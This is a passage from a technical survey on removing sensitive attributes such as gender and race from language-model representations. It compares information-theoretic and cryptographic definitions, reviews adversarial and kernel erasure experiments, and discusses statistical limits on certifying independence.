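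The cryptographic standard also rules out the differences in spread and the products of signs that linear guardedness misses, since both are easy to compute. Meeting the standard makes V-information negligible for any class of efficient rules, because if a rule's forecasts lowered the log loss by more than a negligible amount, some threshold on those forecasts would distinguish the groups.

Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message creates V-information. This doesn't contradict the closure argument, because practical decryption uses the key, and the guarantee covers only observers and processing steps without it.

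### Time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how random data look to an observer with limited computing time. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples, within T steps. They choose the program that minimises

(length of P in bits) + E[log₂(1 / P(data))].

The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can use. The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that remains unpredictable.

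A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. The ordinary entropy of the string is at most the length of the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is nearly the full length of the string, and that its epiplexity is close to constant.

A pseudorandom generator gives another way to encrypt an attribute under a short key. For example, a column of one million independent, balanced gender labels can be XORed with a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed. If different seeds give different strings, the mutual information between the encrypted column and the labels is 1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits. An observer with unlimited time could narrow the original labels down to 2²⁵⁶ possible columns, then identify the right one by learning the gender of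 a few hundred people. If the generator is secure, an efficient observer cannot use those known labels to predict anyone else's.

Time-bounded entropy resembles V-entropy with V as the class of all programs that run within T steps, but V-entropy doesn't penalize long programs. Suppose a rule takes 10,000 bits to write down and reduces log loss by 0.1 bits per person. Adding it to the program lowers the sum of program length and log loss only for datasets of more than 100,000 people. On a smaller dataset, the attribute could appear unpredictable under time-bounded entropy, while V-information would include the full 0.1 bits. V-information is therefore the safer measure if an observer could get the rule from someone else.

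Finzi and colleagues also object that a limit on V restricts the time needed to make a prediction but not the time needed to find the predictor. They count both in their own measurements. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the result of four updates to a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, under a simple rule called rule 30. They hid h of the starting cells. The models' loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation this required grew exponentially with h. With less training, the same data looked more random.

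### Why learned erasure does not inherit the guarantee

An edit such as LEACE, or a network trained against an adversary, usually has no secret key and no reduction to a hard problem. A cryptographic guarantee would require a proof that any efficient program that predicts gender from R could be turned into an efficient solution to a problem widely believed to be hard. The step that turned 51% accuracy into near certainty relied on the algebra of squares, but nobody has a comparable way to turn one person's BERT vector into thousands of fresh vectors from people of the same gender. These methods also usually have no security parameter to increase if the protection is too weak.

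Failed probes also don't show that prediction is hard. Suppose A is the product of 50 signs out of 100, and the observer doesn't know which 50. No single sign or product of two signs correlates with A, so a network trained by small improvements gets almost no guidance and will usually fail. But if the signs are written as bits, each labelled example becomes a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination on about 110 random examples will almost always identify the 50 signs. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof that learners need exponentially many examples for such problems if their memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of signs. That limit doesn't apply to elimination, which stores about 100² bits.

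Making the original input hard to reconstruct isn't enough either. Goldwasser and Micali give the example of gˣ modulo a suitable large prime, where g is a fixed, well-chosen number. Recovering x is believed to be hard, but anyone can quickly find out whether x is even. Similarly, it might be infeasible to recover a prompt from a hidden state but easy to predict the author's gender from it.

### An attribute encrypted inside the representation

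The encryption discussed so far has been deliberate, but *LEACE* raises the possibility that the original representation X already contains A in encrypted form. The paper conjectures that it is intractable to edit X "nondestructively" so that no non-linear adversary can recover A, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. It also suggests that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it, and extracting an encrypted attribute could be infeasible.

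The word "nondestructively" matters because destroying an encrypted attribute can be easy. If one coordinate of X holds an encrypted gender label and nothing else, deleting that coordinate removes the label without decrypting it. Removal is harder when one encrypted block contains both gender and profession, because an editor without the key may have to keep the whole block or discard it all. *LEACE* suggests that if the data come from a known algorithm, it may be possible to remove the attribute's influence within that algorithm, for example by preventing gender from entering the block.

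An encrypted label that efficient observers can't read already meets the cryptographic standard, so it may not need removing. But because a representation could contain such a label, efficient tests alone cannot confirm that I(R;A) = 0. Without the key, no efficient test could distinguish an encrypted gender label from an encrypted, unrelated random bit, even with many labelled examples.

A later layer of the same model might hold the decryption key in its weights. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under an erasure constraint would learn to encode the attribute in a completely non-linear way. Encryption is the worst case, but ordinary language models do not seem to encrypt gender, since simple classifiers can predict it from their vectors.

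### Guarantees can expire

If I(R;A) = 0, no future algorithm or computer can recover A from R. New side information can still expose the attribute, as K did in the XOR example. A cryptographic guarantee can also fail if somebody finds a faster attack or builds a better computer. For example, a large enough quantum computer could factor n and decrypt every attribute hidden by Goldwasser and Micali's scheme.

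Earlier in 2026, an AI system working with a human researcher found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme under review by NIST, the US standards agency. CyberScoop reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Halving 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Signatures prevent forgery rather than hide data, but encryption also depends on estimates of how much work an attack would take.

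On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time (slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential). Otto reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that the algorithm was found with unreleased Claude models. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards based on such lattices, because it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The group expects the attack to improve.

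A quasi-polynomial attack takes longer than polynomial time, so it would not violate a definition that covers only polynomial-time observers. But it would mean that increasing the key size adds much less protection than people had believed. The asymptotic definition also doesn't establish whether any particular key size is large enough, which depends on the best known attack.

Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

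The same could happen to published representations. A hospital can re-encrypt the records it still holds, but not the copies others have downloaded. If no recipient needs to recover an encrypted attribute, the hospital can delete it before release, so no future attack on the encryption can expose it.

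## How far removal has carried over between observers in experiments

Learned edits have no cryptographic proof, so only experiments can show how well they work against observers they were not designed for. Researchers usually edit the vectors to hide an attribute from one kind of observer, then test whether another kind can recover it.

### A fresh classifier against the training adversary

An early test used a second observer of the same kind as the first. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, judged by its emojis, and another was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the tweet author's race (with dialect as a proxy), gender and age.

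While an encoder learned the task, an adversary with one hidden layer learned to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The encoder received the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, which pushed it towards vectors on which the adversary failed.

For race in the sentiment task, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, using the same architecture and data. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The table gives the attacker's accuracy with and without adversarial training.

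| Attribute and task | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mention | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mention | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mention | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all four cases the adversary itself scored around 50%. For gender, its training had removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 percentage points above chance.

The attacker probably did better than the adversary because it trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained against one that changed at every step. Guardedness depends on the best rule in V, and the adversary's rule was far from the best. A narrow class cannot explain the gap, because the adversary and the attacker could use exactly the same rules. Memorisation does not explain it either. If the encoder had hidden the attribute only on the tweets it trained on, attackers would have failed on those tweets, but they scored between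 58.1% and 64.3% there.

Making the adversary stronger helped only sometimes. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary did better than the original, even with 8,000 hidden units instead of 300. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task.

### Three classes attacking each other

Xu and colleagues did change the class of observer, using a kernel density rule (which predicts A by a weighted vote of the training examples), a two-layer neural network and a three-layer one. The attribute A was gender in census data (Adult), age in credit records (German), and 18 combinations of age and gender in health records (Heritage).

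For each class, they trained a representation to have as little V-information about A as possible, and then attacked it with all three classes. The results for each dataset form a three-by-three matrix, with a row for each attacking class and a column for each class that a representation was trained against. Each cell shows how well the attack worked. The smallest number in a row was usually on the diagonal, so an attacker usually learned least from representations trained against its own class.

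In one example, they trained the vectors against the kernel density rule. A two-dimensional plot showed the groups more evenly spread than before, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. (AUC is the same measure as AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.)

Some of the pattern in the matrix may come from incomplete training. A three-layer network with enough units can reproduce any two-layer network, so vectors with zero V-information for three-layer networks of that size would also have zero for two-layer networks. If a two-layer attacker learns more from vectors trained against three-layer networks than from vectors trained against two-layer networks, then the three-layer training did not bring V-information to zero.

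### From one kernel to another

*Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (Ravfogel et al., 2022) tested many more pairs of edits and attackers. The edits used five single kernels and two mixtures of them, one with learned weights and one with equal weights. The attackers were support vector machines with the same seven kernels, plus a neural network with one hidden layer. Before any edit, the support vector machines predicted gender from the word vectors with over 99% accuracy, whichever kernel they used.

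| Attacker | Accuracy when the edit used the same kernel and settings | Accuracy with fixed settings, across all seven edits |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 93–96% |
| Laplace | 75% | 89–94% |
| Linear | 54% | 54–65% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 97–98% |
| Equal mixture | 49% | 49–64% |
| Neural network | – | 97% |

The accuracies in the last column depend much more on the attacker than on the edit. The polynomial, Gaussian and neural-network attackers scored 98%, 96% and 97% after an edit with a linear kernel, and exactly the same after an edit with a Gaussian kernel. The non-linear edit therefore gave no extra protection against observers it did not target.

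The two mixtures show how a probe can fail even if its class is large enough. They combine the same kernels and differ only in their weights, but the learned mixture recovered gender almost perfectly while the equal mixture stayed at 49% against five of the seven edits. Any mixture that gives each kernel some weight can use the features of all of them, so the equal mixture probably also included rules that recover gender, but fitting the support vector machine did not find them. An auditor who used only the equal mixture, or only the sigmoid kernel, would have passed most of these edits.

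### Obliviator

More recent methods aim for independence instead of protection against one class of observers. Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, works in rounds of two steps. First, a small network learns to map the vectors to new ones that have low HSIC with the attribute but high HSIC with the original vectors. In the supervised version, it also keeps HSIC with the task labels high. Second, the method solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the new vectors that correlate strongly with the information to be kept and have zero covariance with chosen features of the attribute. The values of those functions are the input to the next round.

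The number of training rounds affected the result. When Akbari and colleagues trained the network only once, with either one or four hidden layers, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first but levelled off above chance.

They tested the method on Bias in Bios and on two datasets from the Twitter corpus that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. The BERT vectors were either *frozen* (BERT was left as its developers released it) or *fine-tuned* (BERT was first trained further on the task). They tested each set of edited vectors against ten attackers: a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel at seven settings, and three training runs of a network with two hidden layers. The reported leakage is the highest accuracy among the ten.

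By this measure, every earlier method in the comparison left some of the attribute recoverable. These methods included KRaM, a non-linear method from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), and the repeated deletion procedure from *Null It Out*. The table shows how far above chance the attackers remained after the best of these methods, with chance defined as always guessing the more common group.

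| Dataset | Fine-tuned, supervised | Frozen, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios (gender) | 14 points | 8 points |
| Tweets, sentiment (race) | 13 points | 9 points |
| Tweets, mention (race) | 12 points | 12 points |

Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to about chance in all six cases. The last few points took most of the time. On frozen BERT vectors without profession labels, reducing gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

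How much task accuracy fell depended on the language model. Obliviator removed gender from a DeepSeek model's vectors with only a mild loss of profession accuracy when it had access to profession labels. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the trade-off on BERT reflects how BERT mixes gender and profession, and not necessarily a link between them in the world.

Random forests and a network with five hidden layers did no better than the original ten attackers. But the paper's appendix shows that such agreement can be misleading. After one round of training with the four-layer network, the neural-network attackers were at chance, while one of the support vector machines reached about 80%. When the researchers applied the eigenvalue step to the same vectors, which reduced their dimension, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. Akbari and colleagues conclude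 that the networks had failed because they were hard to train, not because gender was gone.

That explanation is plausible but not certain. The eigenvalue step is a non-linear transformation, so an attacker that applies it before a small network can use rules that the small network might not be able to represent alone. The original failure could have come from poor training, a class of rules that was too small, or both.

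The paper also reports that the five-layer network's accuracy on its own training data fell to near chance as erasure progressed. The researchers regard this as stronger evidence than a failure on new data, because a flexible network can normally memorise its training examples. They add that some classifier could probably still fit the training data, since it consists of finitely many vectors in a high-dimensional space. A low training score can result from overlap between the groups or from poor training of the network.

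### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai and colleagues propose a simpler method with the same aim. An encoder turns X into R, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from R and A. Because the decoder receives A separately, R does not need to contain it. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between R and A.

Their theorem assumes that X = f(U, A), where U is everything in the vector except the attribute A. U and A must be independent, and no two combinations of U and A may produce the same X. If X has finitely many possible values, the groups' distributions are then permutations of each other. Under that condition, a fixed rule could reach the cap on retained information in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

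The theorem also requires that R be exactly independent of A and that the decoder reconstruct X perfectly. For any R that is computed from X by a fixed rule and is independent of A,

I(R;X) = H(X|A) − H(X|R,A).

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so R retains H(X|A), the most that any erased representation can.

The theorem therefore explains why R keeps so much, but not why A is gone, because it assumes independence. The results for imperfect training have the same limitation. Simai and colleagues prove that a small reconstruction error means little of U is lost, provided that small errors in X do not become large errors in U. They do not prove a corresponding limit on how much an observer can learn about A when the HSIC is small but not zero.

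They also tested what happens when U and A are related, which breaks the assumption, using synthetic data in which one of three coordinates of U influenced a four-valued attribute. A neural-network probe's accuracy in recovering the attribute stayed near the chance level of 25% however strong the influence was. R gradually lost information about the influencing coordinate, which made it less useful, but kept the other two.

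On the BERT vectors for Bias in Bios, the main attacker was a network with five hidden layers. With gender accuracy at about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "man", the new method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. On vectors from a Llama model, the new method kept about 81% and Obliviator between 66% and 74%, but gender was still clearly recoverable in that comparison, with an accuracy of about 63%.

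The researchers trained each attacker three times and reported its best result, which is cautious because it makes leakage look higher. But they also trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best combination of high task accuracy and low leakage, which makes leakage look lower. They applied the same protocol to the competing methods.

Three other kinds of attacker gave a more mixed picture:

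| Attacker | Gender, Bias in Bios | Race, mention | Race, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

For race in the mention dataset, the four-layer network detected less than three points of leakage, although Simai and colleagues had chosen it after searching for the strongest probe. A nearest-neighbour classifier, a much simpler method that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, detected more than seven.

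They also tested for dependence with a permutation test, which doesn't require training a classifier. The test computes the HSIC between R and A, then recomputes it many times with the values of A shuffled among the tweets. If the real value is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They ran it on 20 separate samples of each size, so about one of the 20 runs at each size would reject independence by chance.

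| Edited vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the unedited BERT vectors, the test rejected independence every time, even with 1,000 tweets. The edit therefore greatly weakened the dependence, but the results at 5,000 tweets are strong evidence that some remained in both datasets.

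The sentiment dataset is more instructive, because no attacker in the earlier table beat the baseline there by more than one point. Its groups are unequal, at 63% and 37%, so accuracy can stay at the baseline while R still carries information, as in the earlier example with a 10% minority.

### Old observers and observers who know the edit

Simai and colleagues also used their decoder for *steering*, which means changing an attribute instead of removing it. Those experiments compare observers that existed before an edit with observers trained after it.

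In one experiment, researchers changed the final hidden states of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B so that it would continue a biography as if the person were of the other gender. When they used activation addition, a standard method that adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, the model's unchanged output layer preferred words of the new gender in 92.6% of cases. But a newly trained probe recovered the person's original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit, presumably because the added vector marked which group each person came from. Testing with only the output layer would have made the original gender seem mostly gone, although it had become easier to detect.

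In another experiment, researchers steered the hidden states of a Qwen model from toxic towards non-toxic text. One method, MiMiC, matches the averages and covariances of the two groups with an invertible linear map plus a shift. New probes recovered the original toxicity label from the steered states with 71.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the researchers first undid the map, as anyone who knew it could.

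If the probes were the neural networks that the paper uses elsewhere, undoing the map should not have been necessary. A network's first layer takes linear combinations of its inputs, so it can incorporate the inverse map without making the network larger. Undoing the map would therefore make no new rules available, and the difference of 13.6 points would come from training.

### What a failed attack rules out

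A single successful observer refutes the claim that an attribute has been removed from everyone. It also gives a minimum size for the leak. If two groups are equally common and an observer is right with probability p, then

I(R;A) ≥ 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The nearest-neighbour accuracy of 57.3% implies at least 0.015 bits, and the 63.1% that Elazar and Goldberg's attacker reached for race implies at least 0.05 bits. (Both figures ignore sampling error.)

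Failed attacks do not set an upper limit on how much information remains. When the attribute is a product of signs, for example, logistic regression learns nothing even though the mutual information is a full bit. Akbari and colleagues conclude from their probes that Obliviator consistently achieves full erasure, and they point out that minimising HSIC enforces independence. But it enforces independence only if the HSIC of the whole population reaches exactly zero, and training minimises an approximation computed from a sample. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that the support vector machines, networks and random forests the team trained could not do noticeably better than chance. This is still useful, especially since the same ten attackers succeeded against every earlier method in the comparison.

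An attack can fail because its class of predictors is too narrow or because training missed a good rule within the class. Better training can help only in the second case. Linear probes after LEACE are the clearest example of the first, because a theorem rules out success on the data used to fit the edit. Fitting a logistic regression is also a convex problem, so standard training gets as close as desired to the lowest possible log loss. Training a deep network, however, can stop at a poor rule when a much better one is available, and the next person to try may find it.

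One way to distinguish these cases is to check whether the observer that failed to recover the attribute could have represented the rule a successful attacker used. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary could have, because it had the same architecture as the attacker. A linear probe could not have represented the rule of the neural network that recovered gender after *Null It Out*. In the Obliviator example, nobody has shown whether the small networks could have represented the support vector machine's rule.

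If the adversary's class is too narrow, the developer needs a richer one. If the adversary trains badly, extra capacity may do nothing, as with Elazar and Goldberg's 8,000 hidden units, though using several adversaries at once may help a little. An auditor can guard against both problems by training new attackers after the edit is final, restarting each one several times, and including methods as different as networks and nearest neighbours. The auditor should also repeat the attacks after reducing the dimension of the vectors and after undoing any invertible step, because each change exposed information that earlier probes missed.

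## What finite data can establish under each definition

A modest sample is enough to confirm a successful attack. Suppose a probe correctly guesses a balanced attribute for 57.3% of 10,000 people whose data was not used to train it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, implies with 95% confidence that the probe's true accuracy is at least 56%. The formula from the previous section then implies that R carries at least 0.01 bits of information about A, whatever the distribution of R.

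A claim of removal must instead establish that the leakage is *at most* some small amount. The same 10,000 guesses can't establish this, because another observer might guess more accurately.

### Leakage to a stated class

For a sufficiently limited class, Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives limits in both directions. Fit the best rule in V to N people, once with R and once without it, and subtract the two average log losses on those same people. The result is the *empirical V-information*, Î_V. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

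|I_V(R→A) − Î_V(R→A)| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

The last term accounts for random variation in who is sampled. B caps the size of the log-probabilities that rules in V may assign, so no single person can move the average much. Logistic regression with unlimited weights has no such cap, so the theorem applies to it only if the analyst limits the weights. A smaller δ means more confidence but a wider margin. Halving this term takes four times as many people.

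ℜ_N is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures its capacity to fit noise. If each person is randomly assigned a sign, +1 or −1, the best rule in the class is the one whose log-probabilities follow the signs most closely. ℜ_N is how closely the best rule follows them, averaged over random assignments. It is zero for a class with a single rule and stays high for a class that can match any pattern. For most classes used in practice, it shrinks like 1/√N.

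Xu and colleagues work out the margin for rules that predict a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that is linear in R, with a limit on the weights. If R and A both have length at most 1 and δ is 0.05, the margin at 90% confidence is about 31.5/√N nats, which is 0.32 nats for 10,000 people and 0.03 for a million. The V-information cannot exceed 0.5 nats in this setting.

A measured zero therefore rules out little at these sample sizes. With 10,000 people, it is compatible with an R that explains 63% of the variance of a balanced attribute. With a million, R could still be a copy of A that is right 63% of the time. Shrinking the margin to 0.001 nats would take about a billion people.

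The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Welfert, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features*, derive a sharper limit for squared error. The rule that fits a sample best does at least as well on that sample as the rule that is truly best in the class. The truly best rule doesn't depend on the sample, so its error there is close to its true error. If A is 0 or 1 and predictions stay between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule in the class has a true mean squared error below

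(lowest error on the sample) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

This formula has no complexity term, but a flexible class still gives a weaker bound because it overfits the sample. Suppose a balanced A is independent of an R with 768 coordinates, the length of a standard BERT vector. On 10,000 people, a linear regression will explain about 7.7% of the variance in A by chance. The margin adds another 4.9%, so a researcher could claim only, with 95% confidence, that no linear rule explains more than about 13%. With a million people, this bound drops to 0.6%.

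Data can support the claim that V-information is below some ε, but never that it is exactly zero. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad et al., 2024), a set of V-information tests for datasets, uses a tolerance of 0.01 bits because an estimate can land slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. Xu's bound doesn't cover the exact zero that LEACE produces on the sample it was fitted to, because R then depends on that sample.

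Both limits also assume that the rule that best fits the sample has been found, so they overstate the protection if a neural network's training stops at a poor rule.

### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information allows every rule for predicting the attribute, not just those in a limited class. Many estimators for high-dimensional data train a network to tell real pairs, such as a vector and its owner's attribute, from shuffled ones. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) describes the weaknesses of several such estimators. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) compares each real pair with the shuffled pairs in a batch of n, and its estimate cannot exceed ln n. With a batch of 1,000, the estimate is at most about 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, whatever the true value.

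The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no such ceiling. But its variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats, even if the network has found the ideal function. With 10,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least 0.01 nats if the true value is 1 bit, and at least 220 nats if the true value is 20 nats.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and is right 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with probability at least 96% the bound it reports is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples, that is about 47 bits. The proof uses the fact that if a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no value twice, and so will look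 the same as a sample from infinitely many values. The 2 ln N term is the entropy of N² equally likely values.

These results concern large values of mutual information. A binary attribute such as gender has at most 1 bit, so the results don't rule out detecting it. They do affect claims about how much other information an edit preserves, since I(R;X) can be very large.

For removal, the bigger problem is that CPC, NWJ and related estimators give lower bounds on mutual information. Each searches for a function that separates real pairs from shuffled ones, and a poor search gives a low estimate. An eraser trained to reduce the estimate can do so by removing information or by making the search fail, much as Elazar and Goldberg's encoder learned to defeat its adversary. In Song and Ermon's tests on images, estimators that model the distributions directly did badly when the true value was low,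 and failed to return zero for independent variables.

### Why no test can confirm independence

The space of possible vectors R can be divided into 10 billion equally likely cells. In one hypothetical world, a separate coin toss decides each person's attribute A, so R and A are independent. In another, a single coin toss for each cell decides the attribute of everyone in that cell, so R determines A completely.

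A researcher with data on 10,000 people has about a 99.5% chance of never seeing the same cell twice. If no cell repeats, the attributes look like 10,000 separate coin tosses in both worlds. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time in the first world can therefore detect the second no more than about 5.5% of the time, averaged over all possible lists.

Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, prove a general version for continuous data. For any sample size and any test with a controlled false alarm rate, there is a distribution with a fixed amount of dependence that the test detects hardly more often than it gives false alarms. They also prove that another test would detect that same distribution with a moderate sample, so the data contain enough evidence, but the researcher doesn't know which pattern to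 look for.

The usual remedy is to assume the dependence is smooth, roughly that people with similar vectors have similar chances of having the attribute. Neighbours can then stand in for repeats. Akbari and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for Obliviator, their HSIC-based eraser. They point out that without some limit on the functions, very complex ones would show apparent dependence in a finite sample even between independent variables. The assumption seems reasonable for unedited BERT vectors, from which simple classifiers easily learn gender. It is less safe after an edit, because training against smooth functions may remove the smooth part of the dependence and leave the rest.

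A permutation test controls false alarms without assuming smoothness, so a rejection of independence is reliable. A failure to reject is much weaker evidence. When Simai and colleagues tested their edited vectors, they found dependence only in the larger samples.

Another option is to assume a form for the distribution. Welfert and colleagues consider a healthcare company whose internal red team has limited data and simple models but wants a guarantee against the strongest possible adversary. They extend their limit to all observers by subtracting an *approximation error*, the mean squared difference between the best rule in the class and the true probability P(A = 1 | R). In the example with women at 0 and men at ±1, the best linear rule always predicts ½, while the true probability is always 0 or 1. The approximation error is therefore ¼, the entire variance of A, so subtracting it leaves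 no guarantee. They can bound this error in advance only in specified cases, such as when the groups are normally distributed and Gaussian noise of known size is added.

Some learning methods approach the best possible observer for every distribution, but only as the sample grows without limit. *F-BLEAU* (2019) uses nearest-neighbour rules with this property to estimate leakage from systems whose workings are unknown. In the world with the list of coin tosses, a nearest-neighbour rule with 10,000 examples would still do no better than chance.

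Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study when confidence intervals for P(A = 1 | R) that are valid for every distribution can shrink towards zero width. If R is continuous and A is not already certain from R, they cannot, however large the sample. If R has M equally likely values, the smallest achievable width for a sample of n people is proportional to M^¼/√n, so it can shrink towards zero only if M is well below n², which is 100 million for 10,000 people. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also proves that the width goes to zero as the sample grows when the number of values is fixed. A developer who wants a provable limit can therefore design R to have few values.

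### Upper limits by construction

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. The best possible observer guesses the more likely group in each cell, so limiting how well any observer can do requires only counting the members of each group in each cell.

Suppose R has four values, women and men are equally common, and a researcher counts 2,500 people at each value. The encoder's training data must not include these people.

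| Value of R | Share of women | Upper limit on the larger group's true share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 49% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 49% | 53.6% |

All four limits hold together with 96% confidence. The researcher also has to allow for uncertainty about how common each value is. If another 10,000 people are spread evenly over the four values, this adds only 0.03 percentage points to the average limit and lowers the confidence to 95%. The average limit is then 53.6%, so with 95% confidence no observer can guess gender from R more accurately than that.

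The parity gap of any decision is at most twice the excess over 50%, or about 7.2 percentage points. For a balanced attribute, the mutual information in bits is never larger than the largest gap, so I(R;A) is at most 0.072 bits. The gap in the sample was 2 points. With a hundred times as many people and the same shares, the certified limit would fall to 2.5 points.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of values increases. If the first 10,000 people were spread evenly across 400 values, with the 25 people at each value split 13 to 12, the same calculation would establish only that the gap is at most 72 points.

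On a dataset of health records, with age as the attribute, Jovanović and colleagues certified a gap of at most 39.1 points for a representation. Their own classifier had a gap of 26.2 points on it. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. In other tests on the same data, the certified limit was much looser, reaching 73 points where the measured gap was at most 20.

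Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, offer a similar guarantee without restricting R to a few values. They train an adversary on one part of the data, compute a confidence interval for its parity gap on another part, and release the representation only if the whole interval is within the chosen tolerance. The interval accounts for sampling error, but the guarantee for all observers also assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, and in practice it is a trained network. On the list of coin tosses, that network would stay near chance, so the test could approve a representation that fully reveals the attribute. They considered using theoretical upper bounds instead, but found them too loose to leave a useful representation.

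Adding known noise gives an upper limit without any search for an adversary. *PAC Privacy* (2022) adds Gaussian noise to the output of a process whose workings may be unknown, and sets the amount automatically to keep mutual information low. The underlying inequality, which *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) also uses, is

I(X;R) ≤ ½ ln det(I + Σ_M Σ_B⁻¹),

where Σ_M is the covariance of the vectors before the noise, Σ_B is the covariance of the noise, and the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. If every vector has length at most 1 and each coordinate receives independent noise with variance σ², the right-hand side is at most 1/(2σ²) nats. A standard deviation of 8.5 keeps it below 0.01 bits. By the data processing inequality, I(R;A) is also below 0.01 bits, and the researcher needs no data to know this. The drawback is that the same limit applies to profession and everything else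 in the vector, so noise on this scale leaves almost nothing useful.

Meeting the cryptographic standard also has to be established from how the representation was constructed, because data can refute a claim of security but not confirm one. Measuring an advantage of size γ requires on the order of 1/γ² observations, so an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ would require about 2⁸⁰. Nobody can test every efficient program either.

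### Observers with limited data

An attacker with no more data than a researcher may also miss a dependence that the researcher's tests miss. Suppose R is one of 100,000 equally common codes, and a fixed random list assigns a value of A to each code. An observer with 1,000 labelled examples has seen about 1% of the codes and guesses new people's attributes with 50.5% accuracy. With a million examples, the observer has seen nearly all the codes and guesses correctly more than 99.99% of the time. If V contains every possible list, the V-information is 1 bit regardless of how many examples the observer has.

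Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the rule is to learn. They imagine a sender who knows everyone's vector and attribute, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The sender transmits the attributes in as few bits as possible, using an *online code*. The first t₁ attributes cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible values. Both sides then train the same probe on those examples and use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. The total is

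L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(attributes in block i + 1 | their vectors),

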